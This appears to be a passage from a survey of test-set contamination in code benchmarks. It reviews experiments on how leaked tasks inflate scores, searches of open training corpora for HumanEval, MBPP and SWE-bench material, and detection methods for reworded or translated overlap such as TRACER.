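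Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* that dropping overlapping examples from the test set can still give the wrong score if contamination is related to difficulty. They used Hubble, a family of models that come in pairs. Both models in a pair train on the same ordinary text, but one also trains on questions from five benchmarks, repeated up to 256 times. The clean model's answers therefore show what the other model would probably have scored without those questions.

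Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and 30 unusually hard ones were in the training data. A model that had not seen them would solve 20% of those 30 and 60% of the other 70, for a total of 48%. A model trained on them solves all 30 from memory and 60% of the rest, and scores 72%. Dropping the 30 lowers its score to 60%, which is still above 48% because the remaining tasks are easier than the full test. If the leaked tasks had been unusually easy, dropping them would have made the score too low.

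Wei and colleagues correct for this by estimating the probability that each task was contaminated and the probability that a clean model would solve it. The more likely a task is to be contaminated, the more their estimate relies on the predicted result instead of the observed one. To calibrate the contamination probabilities, they propose that developers add some test examples to the training data at known rates, which outside researchers can't do with a finished model.

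### Questions without answers, and answers without questions

A training corpus may contain only part of a benchmark example, such as the solution without the task description. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters for code in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*. They pre-trained two small language models, RoBERTa (125 million parameters) and GPT-2 (150 million), on functions from CodeSearchNet. In separate runs, they added only the inputs of the test examples, only the outputs, both as separate items, or both joined together. The tasks were translating, generating and summarizing code.

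After 50 passes through the fine-tuning data, none of these made a significant difference. Without fine-tuning, however, joined pairs raised GPT-2's scores by 14% to 85% on one measure of code generation. These increases may be small in absolute terms because the scores were very low. Even after fine-tuning, GPT-2 scored only about 1 out of 100 on generating Java.

Yang and colleagues could not retrain larger models, so they took functions from the published training data of LLaMA and StarCoder and compared each model's results on the originals and on versions with changed names. Again, the difference was significant only for joined pairs, where the question and answer appeared together in training. The researchers argue that a model has to see both together to learn the link between them.

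Results from a larger experiment on translation between human languages partly agree. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) first removed existing overlap from their test data, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. Adding only the test set's source sentences or only their translations to the training data had small and inconsistent effects. Adding them as pairs, in the format of the test, raised the larger model's score by up to 30 BLEU points. The gain was much smaller on a newer test set that they had not added to the training data, so most of the increase came from memorization rather than better translation.

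But Kocyigit and colleagues also found that adding both halves as separate items inflated scores more than adding the translations alone, especially in the larger model. Yang and colleagues trained small models, so their results may understate the risk from halves that appear separately. Whether the halves appear together or separately hardly matters for many code benchmarks, because a copy of a HumanEval solution often has its description right above it.

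### Forgetting contaminated examples

A model that saw a test example early in pre-training may not benefit from it by the end. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They repeated some questions as many as 144 times and kept 10,000 others out as a comparison. The amount of text followed the Chinchilla rule, a guideline named after a Google DeepMind model, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Accuracy was as follows:

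| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added almost 16 points to the scores of the two larger models. Longer training shrank the effect. In the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points with twice as much training as the Chinchilla rule recommends, but nothing measurable with 15 times as much. Developers now usually train for much longer than the rule recommends.

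To test whether the model was forgetting the copies, Bordt and colleagues put them all into one early stretch of training, then continued with fresh, clean text. After training on another five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, the model was no more accurate on questions with 144 copies than on unseen ones. When they instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, the effect of the copies levelled off above zero. Copies spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than copies bunched near the beginning or the end. Kocyigit and colleagues also found that evenly spread copies inflated scores the most. Real contamination probably looks more like this, since developers usually shuffle their data.

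Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If the learning rate at step *i* is γᵢ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the existing parameters by 1 − γᵢλ. The direct contribution of an update at step *t*, by the time training ends at step *T*, has shrunk by the factor

(1 − γₜ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₜ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_T λ)

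With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each training step multiplies an earlier update's contribution by 0.99997, so about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. The models in the experiments forgot faster than this, so Bordt and colleagues treat the product of these factors as a rough upper limit on what is left. They use it to estimate that Meta's much larger Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data, but the calculation does not show this for the rest.

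Another experiment tested forgetting directly in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Adding four copies of four benchmarks partway through training raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, although about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the contamination experiment in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Four copies of a question added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19. After long training, a few copies can therefore have little effect on scores, while many copies still raise them clearly.

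### What later training brings back

A model may retain something of a benchmark even after its scores stop showing it. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested this with MBPP and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained existing Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of each test set into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated versions' scores jumped, then fell until both versions scored about the same.

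The researchers then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' training tasks, without including any test tasks. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for things like passing tests. The contaminated version scored more than 2 points higher in all but one case, and the largest gap was about 4 points.

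That evidence is weak for code. MBPP has 500 test tasks, and at a pass rate near 50%, Kocyigit and Yildirim's formula gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way for each comparison. This margin doesn't include chance differences between training runs. Most of the support comes from the gaps having the same direction across models and in mathematics as well.

HumanEval, which was not added to the training data, served as a check on whether the contaminated models had become better at programming in general. After supervised fine-tuning, they had an advantage on MBPP but not on HumanEval, which suggests memorization. After reinforcement learning, they were also somewhat ahead on HumanEval, so some of what they gained from the leaked tasks carried over to new ones.

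These results seem to conflict with those of Hernández López and colleagues, who found that full fine-tuning weakened the effect of overlap. The amount of fine-tuning probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues found that the effect was still visible in GPT-2 after a little fine-tuning but disappeared after a lot. A short round of training may teach a model to use what it has memorized, but longer training may overwrite the memorized material.

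### Why small models may not predict large ones

The most direct evidence that larger models gain more from contamination comes from Kocyigit and colleagues, whose 8-billion-parameter model gained on average 2.5 times as much as their 1-billion-parameter model. Both models trained on the same 325 billion tokens, which is about 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for the smaller model but only twice the optimal amount for the larger one. Bordt and colleagues found that extra training reduces the effect of contamination, so the larger model's shorter training relative to its size may explain some of the difference. Kocyigit and colleagues also caution that the trend might not continue in larger models.

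Experiments on small models can also understate the effect because the models can't do the task at all. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Like most code benchmarks, MATH requires a written solution rather than a choice from a list. Up to ten copies barely raised the models' scores, and around 100 copies raised them sharply. But 100 copies of the test set amount to about 140 million tokens, which is a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's.

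When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, their level without contamination. A model this weak has to reproduce a whole solution from memory. A stronger model might only need to remember which method works, so fewer copies might be enough to help it, and they might still help when the problems are reworded. Consistent with this, Kocyigit and colleagues found that leaked translations did not help at all in three languages otherwise absent from the training data, which suggests that a model needs some ability before it can use a leaked answer.

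Timing may matter as much as size, because little new data follows a benchmark that enters in the last stage of training. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* describes an extreme case in which researchers fine-tuned code models directly on parts of HumanEval or MBPP, and pass@1 rose on the leaked benchmark.

The leaks in *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) ranged from a quarter of the benchmark to all of it. Even exposure late in training doesn't guarantee a large gain. The developers of *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models, deliberately included benchmark test sets in the final stage of training an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose only to about the level of the best comparable models, a smaller gain than the developers had expected.

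A large commercial model's greater capacity tends to increase memorization, while its longer training tends to increase forgetting. Outsiders can't calculate the net effect because they usually don't know how many copies of a benchmark were in the training data or when the model saw them. The code experiments used short tasks, mostly single functions. None added SWE-bench's gold patches to a training corpus, so they don't show how many copies a model would need to see before it could reproduce a fix inside a large project.

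## Searching open pre-training corpora for benchmark solutions

When a developer publishes a pre-training corpus, researchers can look for a benchmark in it directly. They need enough computing power to search tens or hundreds of gigabytes of files, and a rule for what counts as a match. The result depends heavily on that rule, and published estimates of the share of MBPP tasks with a match range from zero to 65.4%.

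### Looking for a solution anywhere in a file

Riddell and colleagues searched two open corpora for the reference solutions to HumanEval's 164 tasks and MBPP's 500 test tasks. One was The Stack, where they searched 60 gigabytes of Python. The other was the Pile, a general text collection with contents up to 2020, including about 95 gigabytes of GitHub files.

For each solution, the search slid a window of the same length along every file, one character at a time, and compared the text in the window with the solution. The comparison used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, converted to a score out of 100. Because the window can start anywhere, this method can find a function in the middle of a large file.

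Edit distance works badly when variables have been renamed, so for each solution the researchers also ran Dolos, a plagiarism detector made for programming courses, on the 500 passages closest by edit distance. Dolos turns each program into a syntax tree, which records the program's structure without its names and spacing, and measures how much of that structure two programs share. A passage's final score was the higher of its edit-distance and Dolos similarity scores. Running both measures on the whole corpus was not feasible, since the researchers estimated that searching The Stack's Python files for MBPP alone would take 520,000 processor-hours. However, if heavy renaming keeps a copy out of the closest 500, Dolos never processes it.

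One MBPP task shows why the search used both edit distance and Dolos. The task is to find the minimum number of squares that add up to a given number. The Stack contains almost exactly the benchmark's solution, but with most of its lines commented out. The passage scored 91 on edit-distance similarity and 0 on Dolos, which ignores comments.

The researchers counted a solution as seen if its best match scored 100. By that rule, The Stack contained 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions (31 tasks) and 20.8% of MBPP's (104 tasks). The Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval's (20 tasks) and 3.6% of MBPP's (18 tasks). In The Stack, 39.6% of HumanEval's solutions had a match above 90, and 63.4% had one above 80.

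Even a score of 100 does not always mean a copy, as these matches from The Stack show:

| Task | Benchmark solution | Match with a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the *n*th hexagonal number | `return n*(2*n - 1)` | `return n * (2*n - 1)` |
| Find the last digit of a number | `return (n % 10)` | `return (b << 1)` |
| Count the positive numbers in a list | Counts items where `num >= 0` | Counts items where `num == 9` |
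| Count collisions between two lines of *n* cars | `return n**2` | `return n**2` |

The hexagonal-number functions are the same. The matches for the next two tasks have the right structure but do something different, since `b << 1` doubles a number. The hard part of the collision task is realizing that every car in one line meets every car in the other, and an `n**2` in an unrelated program doesn't reveal this.

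Riddell and colleagues acknowledge such false matches. They also point out that their search can miss real matches, because they looked for only one of the many correct solutions to each task and searched only parts of each corpus.

OpenAI and Google published HumanEval and MBPP in 2021, after the latest material in the Pile, so nothing in the Pile can be a copy of either benchmark. The matches there are code that programmers had already written for other purposes, such as `return x + y` and Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, a task that Chen and colleagues could not expect to be new. Some of the MBPP matches may come from websites that its crowdworkers also used. The Stack covers GitHub up to 2022, so it could contain copies of both benchmarks.

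### Comparing 83 benchmarks with one corpus

Zhou and colleagues covered many more benchmarks but used a coarser search. They compared about 109,000 examples from 83 benchmarks with the Python, Java, C and C++ files in StarCoder's training data, which comes from The Stack, for a total of 1.7 trillion pairs. MinHash with LSH flagged likely duplicates. Two people from a team of eight then judged each flagged pair by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers counted exact copies as duplicates, along with code that did the same thing with new names or small changes, and rejected about 70% of the flagged pairs.

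On average, they found 4.8% of the examples in a Python benchmark, 2.8% in a Java benchmark and 0.7% in a C or C++ benchmark. The results for individual benchmarks vary far more than these averages suggest:

| Benchmark | Examples found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench, a Java test of recognizing clones | 508 of 912 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy, real bugs from Python projects | 55 of 501 | 11.0% |
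| SWE-bench Verified | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| SWE-bench | 220 of about 2,520 | 8.7% |
| HumanEval | 3 of 164 | 1.8% |
| APPS | 108 of 10,000 | 1.1% |
| MBPP | 4 of 974 | 0.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, recent programming-contest problems | 0 of 511 | 0% |

The paper reports 10.8% for APPS and lists it among the heavily leaked benchmarks, but 108 out of 10,000 is 1.1%. The count of 108 appears to be right, because the Python counts add up to the paper's stated total of 606 only if it is included. Correcting the percentage lowers the Python average from 4.8% to 4.5%.

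The averages also give every benchmark the same weight, regardless of size. QuixBugs has only 40 tasks but accounts for 2.8 of the 4.8 points in the Python average. The other 35 Python benchmarks average about 1.8% after the APPS correction. In Java, BigCloneBench accounts for 2.1 of the 2.8 points. Zhou and colleagues warn that program-repair benchmarks are especially exposed, with an average of 12.5%, but the eight other than QuixBugs average 1.5%. Across all 83 benchmarks, they found 1,530 overlapping examples, or 1.4% of the total.

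They traced the heavy overlaps to four causes. QuixBugs was in the corpus because the corpus included a GitHub repository with a copy of the entire benchmark. In other cases, the corpus contained projects that a benchmark's creators had taken their examples from, including six of the source projects for BugsInPy. A single repository accounted for 504 of the matches with BigCloneBench. The researchers suspect it was also in the collection behind BigCloneBench, but they couldn't check because the download link had expired.

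The third cause is that people post solutions to problems from coding websites, especially LeetCode. Among the repositories that matched APPS, 36 had "leetcode" in their names.

For SWE-bench, Zhou and colleagues attribute the overlap to GitHub issues, where users report bugs, because StarCoder also trained on those. This explanation is less certain than the others, since they say they searched source files in the three language groups. A SWE-bench example also includes code from before the fix, so a match does not show that the gold patch was in the corpus. Researchers have separately tested whether models can recall these tasks.

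### Searching web crawls

Benchmark tasks also reach models through ordinary web pages, and the corpora that contain these pages are far larger than The Stack's Python files. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable, including the Pile, DCLM-baseline (a filtered web collection), and three web crawls from early 2025.

A program needs an index to search text on this scale. One kind of index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the list runs "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Both occurrences of "ana" are at the start of neighbouring entries, so a program can find and count them without reading the rest. A plain list takes several times as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues used a compressed version called an FM-index, common in genetics, which takes 44% as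 much space as the text. Counting how often a 1,000-character string occurs in the 17 terabytes of DCLM-baseline took about 25 seconds.

They searched for the task descriptions and not the solutions. They cut each description into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at every word, and calculated the share of pieces that occurred somewhere in the corpus:

η = (pieces found in the corpus) / (all pieces)

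A task was "dirty" if η was at least 80%, and "suspicious" if it was between 20% and 80%. Each cell gives the number of dirty tasks, then the number of suspicious ones:

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 164 tasks | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 14 |
| MBPP, 500 tasks | 0 / 16 | 2 / 64 | 5 / 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 0 / 5 | 0 / 26 | 1 / 29 |
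| LiveCodeBench, 880 tasks | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 188 |

Code benchmarks appear much cleaner than some others. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, were dirty. The one dirty SWE-bench task in the January crawl came from a page that did not include the answer, on a website that records proposed code changes.

The suspicious tasks deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Most LiveCodeBench problems appeared after 2022, and the number of suspicious ones rose from 2 in DCLM-baseline to 188 in the 2025 crawl. More likely than not, this is because pages about the problems have since appeared online. Differences in formatting would keep those pages from matching exactly, since the search is sensitive to every capital letter and comma. Some of the tasks may share only stock contest phrases with the web, but that would not easily explain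 so large a rise.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement with a program that also accepts words with similar meanings and missing or extra words. The number of possible variants of a phrase grows very quickly with its length, so the program builds them one word at a time and drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus. For "olympics gold medal", it first collects words similar to "olympics", then extends only those that occur in the text. Most searches of 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web pages took under 0.3 seconds.

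The researchers tested seven benchmarks using a version of Xu and colleagues' rule with ten-token pieces. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the softer search added 36. They read those 36 and judged 29 to be real overlaps. In 11 of the 29, the corpus had the same problem with different numbers, such as two numbers that add up to 139 instead of 25. HumanEval was the only code benchmark, and none of the 36 came from it. This result is weak evidence about code in general, because the corpus consists of educational web pages and the program's measure of word similarity is based on ordinary language.

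### Why the estimates for HumanEval and MBPP disagree

Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *MHPP*, report the highest estimate for MBPP. They ran a leak-detection tool that searches the web for benchmark questions, and it flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test tasks. They also found many of the tasks by hand on sites such as GeeksforGeeks, which publishes programming exercises with solutions. They suggest that crowdworkers copied problems from such sites and that nobody filtered out the copies.

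| Study | What it looked for | Where | Rule for a match | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | Solutions | Any passage in The Stack's Python files | Score of 100 on text or structure | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| Riddell and colleagues | Solutions | Any passage in the Pile's GitHub files | Score of 100 on text or structure | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Benchmark examples | Whole Python files in StarCoder's data | Similarity of 0.7, then a check by people | 1.8% | 0.4% |
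| Xu and colleagues | Task descriptions | Web crawl, January 2025 | 80% of 50-character pieces present | 0% | 1.0% |
| Dai and colleagues | Test tasks | The open web | Flagged by a leak-detection tool | not tested | 65.4% |

The gap between 18.9% and 1.8% for HumanEval is the most puzzling, because both studies searched Python code that StarCoder trained on. The choice of corpus therefore explains little of the gap. A bigger reason is that Zhou and colleagues compared each example with whole files, which easily misses a copy inside a large file. A solution with 50 distinct two-token runs can reach their threshold of 0.7 only if the file has at most 71 distinct runs.

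Their result for Concode suggests that a comparison of this kind can miss many copies. Concode consists of single Java methods, and Allamanis found that 68.7% of it was surplus copies, so it contains a lot of commonly repeated code. Yet the search found none of about 2,000 Concode examples among 20 million Java files. It may have missed copies because a Java method has to sit inside a class, which usually makes the file much larger than the method.

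Checking by hand also lowered their count. Riddell and colleagues counted every automatic score of 100, including pairs like `n % 10` and `b << 1` that a human reader would reject. The hand-checked count therefore tends to be too low, while the count by Riddell and colleagues includes many coincidences. The share of HumanEval solutions with a genuine copy in this data is probably between 1.8% and 18.9%, but neither study narrows that range.

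The result for MBPP also depends on the reference data. A task can be on a public website without being in a particular training corpus, so the 65.4% measures how exposed the benchmark is, not how much of it any one model trained on. Even for web text, the threshold makes a large difference. Counting suspicious tasks along with dirty ones raises Xu and colleagues' figures for the January 2025 crawl from 1.0% to 18.4% for MBPP and from zero to 8.5% for HumanEval.

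These studies also search for different parts of an example. A search for only descriptions or only solutions will miss sources that contain just the other, such as a repository of solutions without problem statements. In the Pile, 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions had a perfect match, but none of its descriptions was flagged as contaminated. This is expected because the Pile predates HumanEval, whose solutions use common code but whose descriptions were newly written. A contamination percentage means little unless the study also reports what it compared, where it searched and how close a match had to be.

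### What survived the builders' own filters

Riddell and colleagues report that the builders of The Stack had already used string matching to remove HumanEval and MBPP, yet their search still found traces of both. String matching removes text only if it contains the string, so a copy with new variable names can pass through. Some of what remained was common code, such as `return x + y`, that was never copied from the benchmarks, and no filter could remove every instance of it without discarding a great deal of ordinary code.

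The developers of StarCoder and similar models filtered for well-known benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP but overlooked many others, as Zhou and colleagues note. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues' search found so few examples from those two benchmarks but all of QuixBugs. Models built by further training StarCoder, such as WizardCoder and OctoPack, inherit whatever it learned from the leaked tasks.

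The researchers recommend checking repository names as well as file contents. A developer could exclude any repository whose name contains the name of a benchmark or a word like "leetcode" or "data-structures". Checking for benchmark names is easy and would have caught the QuixBugs copy. Excluding every repository of practice problems, however, would also remove a lot of useful code that matches no benchmark.

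Searching repository names for benchmark names would miss some duplicates. Three repositories account for 830 of the 1,950 confirmed duplicate pairs, or 43%. One is the QuixBugs copy. The other two, "elasticsearch" and "log-aware-clone-detection", aren't named after a benchmark, so a developer would have to compare their contents with the benchmarks to find the overlap.

### Are the tasks found in a corpus simply easier?

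If models do better on tasks with a match in their training data, memory is one explanation. Another is that short, common functions are both easy to write and likely to turn up in any large collection of code. Riddell and colleagues removed the matched tasks from each benchmark and scored three models again. StarCoderBase, with 15.5 billion parameters, trained on The Stack. Pythia (12 billion) and CodeGen-NL (16 billion) trained on the Pile. For each model, they removed the tasks that matched its own corpus:

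| Benchmark and model | All tasks | Without matches of 100 | Without matches above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, StarCoderBase | 41.6% | 33.8% | 29.7% |
| MBPP, Pythia | 17.8% | 17.0% | 15.8% |
| MBPP, CodeGen-NL | 19.6% | 18.4% | 16.5% |
| HumanEval, StarCoderBase | 30.5% | 22.6% | 20.0% |
| HumanEval, Pythia | 9.8% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| HumanEval, CodeGen-NL | 14.6% | 8.3% | 3.5% |

All the scores fell, and StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia on MBPP shrank from 23.8 points to 13.9 under the loosest rule. The researchers take this as a sign that contamination may explain much of the gap between models. But the models trained on different corpora, so their adjusted scores cover different sets of tasks, which could account for part of the change in the lead.

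The HumanEval results for Pythia and CodeGen-NL are a reason not to attribute these drops to a leak. Pythia lost more than half its score when the researchers removed 20 matched tasks, although the Pile is too old to contain HumanEval. Pythia could solve half of those 20 tasks but only 6 of the other 144. The 20 include easy tasks such as adding two numbers and joining a list of strings. Pythia may have learned these idioms from the Pile, but that is ordinary learning from common code, and a score without the easy tasks would understate what the model can do.

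MBPP allows a better test because few of its tasks matched both corpora. StarCoderBase, which was trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 tasks found there and 33.8% of the other 396. CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of the same 104 and about 21.7% of the rest (estimated from its overall score). The 104 tasks were therefore no easier for a model that had not trained on The Stack, so difficulty is a poor explanation for StarCoderBase's advantage on them.

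This is the strongest evidence in these studies that overlap raises scores on code benchmarks, but it is not a controlled experiment. StarCoderBase trained on much more code than CodeGen-NL, and might do especially well on common GitHub idioms even without close matches in its training data. The data also contain a small inconsistency, since the paper counts only two MBPP tasks as matched in both corpora, but its lists of the most frequent matches have three in common.

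Zhou and colleagues report a larger effect on APPS. StarCoder's 7-billion-parameter version had a pass@1 of 4.4% on leaked test tasks and 0.9% on the others, or 4.9 times as high. The percentages are consistent with the model making three attempts at each of about 45 leaked tasks and solving six of them once each. If so, the result depends on only six correct programs. The difference is probably real, since the model would have solved about 13% of leaked tasks within three attempts, compared with 2.2% of the others. But the true ratio between those two rates could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 12. The comparison also does not adjust for difficulty, which in APPS ranges from beginner exercises to contest questions.

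Many copies of a solution don't guarantee that a model will solve the task either. One MBPP task asks for the sum *n* + (*n* − 2) + (*n* − 4) and so on. The Stack contains ten or more perfect matches for its solution, including one with the same function name, but StarCoderBase wrote a loop that added up every whole number below *n*. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the hard part of this task is understanding the description, which a copy of the code does not supply. This fits Yang and colleagues' experiments, where leaked solutions made a significant difference only when the task descriptions appeared with them.

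## Overlap in meaning that text matching misses

A model can learn a benchmark task from training data that shares none of the benchmark's text. The data may describe the task in other words, solve it in another programming language or with a different algorithm, or include an exercise written by another model that had seen the benchmark.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found thousands of such pairs in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with an open corpus. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and the search matched its Python solution with this function in C:

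```c
double VolSphere(double x){
    return (4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3);
}
```

The C version is wrong because C rounds 4/3 down to 1, but a model could still learn the formula from it. Another MBPP task is to reverse only the vowels in a string. The benchmark's solution collects the vowels in one pass and puts them back in reverse order in a second. A Java file in the corpus does the same job by working inward from both ends of the string and swapping vowels.

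Developers' usual filters remove very few of these pairs. Olmo 3's filter caught 0.1% of the MBPP pairs, and seven filtering methods together caught 0.6%. For a set of Codeforces contest problems, the figures were 5.8% and 10.9%.

An earlier experiment showed how much such material can raise a score. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model rewrite HumanEval with new names, coding styles and implementations, and also translated it into five other programming languages. They then fine-tuned two sizes of CodeLlama, an open code model, on the results and measured pass@1 on the original tasks:

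| Fine-tuned on | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |
| Rewritten Python versions | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| C translations | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translations into all five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |

GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, scored 67.0%. A search for shared runs of ten tokens found none of the rewritten or translated tasks. But the models that improved had trained on versions of the whole test set, so a few reworded tasks in a large corpus should produce much smaller gains.

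### Synthetic exercises as a route for contamination

Developers increasingly train models on exercises and solutions that other models have written. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* describes the risk of doing this with physics problems, and the risk applies equally to code.

 

According to this 2026 paper, the model that writes the exercises may have memorized a test problem from its own training data and can pass it on to a new model through those exercises, even if the new model never trains on the original.

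Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, found convincing examples of overlap in meaning in evol-instruct, a synthetic dataset of about 110,000 coding prompts. HumanEval has a task called `x_or_y`, which returns *x* if *n* is a prime number and *y* otherwise. The closest prompt in evol-instruct describes the same function in wordier English and asks for it in C++. Its examples also use the same numbers, including `x_or_y(7, 34, 12)`, so it almost certainly derives from HumanEval. Other matches are weaker evidence, such as MBPP and evol-instruct both asking for the perimeter of a square, because anyone writing beginner exercises might think of that.

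Matton and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may also arise without copying any benchmark. There are only so many short, self-contained programming exercises, so a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues built the LLM Decontaminator to search for reworded tasks. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find the training examples most similar to each benchmark task. It then uses a strong language model, originally GPT-4, to check whether each example is the same task. The researchers reported matches for 21 of HumanEval's 164 tasks (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a synthetic dataset, 13 (7.9%) in another synthetic dataset called Evol-Instruct-Code, and 31 (18.9%) in a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack. For CodeAlpaca, they checked only the closest example for each task, so they may have missed some matches.

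Audits differ in whether they check for overlap in meaning. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports an audit of web text that models had rephrased for training. The audit looked only for shared runs of ten tokens and flagged at most 0.057% of the documents. That search can easily miss reworded benchmark tasks, the kind of overlap rephrasing is likely to produce. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark tasks by meaning as well as by text.

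Matton and colleagues also wrote a new benchmark, Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), with 161 tasks. When they added evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data of Cohere's Command R model, its score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP but did not change on LBPP. We would expect this if the synthetic data had leaked the older benchmarks.

However, LBPP is also much harder. Its problems had to be ones that a strong model could not solve, and easy exercises may not help with those. Difficulty also confounds comparisons between the benchmarks. Mistral Large scored 92% on HumanEval and 50% on LBPP, but we can't tell how much of that drop is due to contamination and how much to difficulty. Its fall from first place to fifth is somewhat more informative, because harder tasks lower every model's score, but they can also change the ranking.

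### How TRACER labels pairs of tasks

*TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) replaced the yes-or-no question with four labels. Its four-step program compares benchmarks with post-training datasets, which contain the instructions and worked answers that developers use after pre-training.

First, a language model rewrites every task description in a short, standard form. One HumanEval task consists of a function signature, a sentence about brackets and four examples, while a training task in the Magicoder dataset describes "a valid parentheses sequence" in a full paragraph. After rewriting, both are one-sentence requests to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Two of the researchers compared 480 rewritten descriptions with the originals and found that 95% to 100% kept their meaning, depending on the model.

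Second, the program calculates the similarity of each pair's embeddings. It labels pairs that score 0.9 or above as functionally identical and those that score 0.6 or below as unrelated. This left 13,489 of 171,654 candidate pairs for the more expensive third step and cut the estimated cost from $1,636 to $129.

Third, a language model labels the remaining pairs. Apart from the bracket tasks, these examples come from the instructions it receives:

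| Label | One task | The other task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical: one solution works for both | Check that brackets match | Check for a valid parentheses sequence |
| Nearly identical: small changes to the same problem | Return the numbers from 0 to *n* as a string separated by spaces | Print the numbers from 0 to *n* in C++ |
| Shared logic: different problems, same method | Return the *k* largest numbers in a list, sorted | Return the two largest numbers in descending order |
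| Unrelated | Check whether any two numbers are closer than a threshold | Find the *k* numbers closest to *x* |

The boundaries between categories are debatable. Finding the two largest numbers is the first shared-logic task with *k* set to 2, so a reader could reasonably call the two tasks nearly identical.

Fourth, the program drops a pair if either task is trivial, meaning that a single built-in function can do it, such as finding the length of a list. This step removed 18.6% of the flagged pairs. TRACER would probably also drop the paper's own examples of the first two labels, which involve finding the largest number in a list, because the instructions for this step give that operation as an example of a trivial task.

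### How well TRACER works

To test TRACER, Di and colleagues hand-labelled 540 pairs from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench) and three post-training datasets (CodeAlpaca, Evol-CodeAlpaca and Magicoder). TRACER's F1 averaged 0.91 across the four labels with GPT-5 as the language model, and between 0.72 and 0.81 with three other models. Of GPT-5's 59 errors, 37% were mix-ups between neighbouring labels.

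For a comparison with older methods, the researchers counted the first three labels as contaminated:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS, a word search | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Text and syntax matching, adapted from Riddell and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| LLM Decontaminator, using GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| TRACER | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

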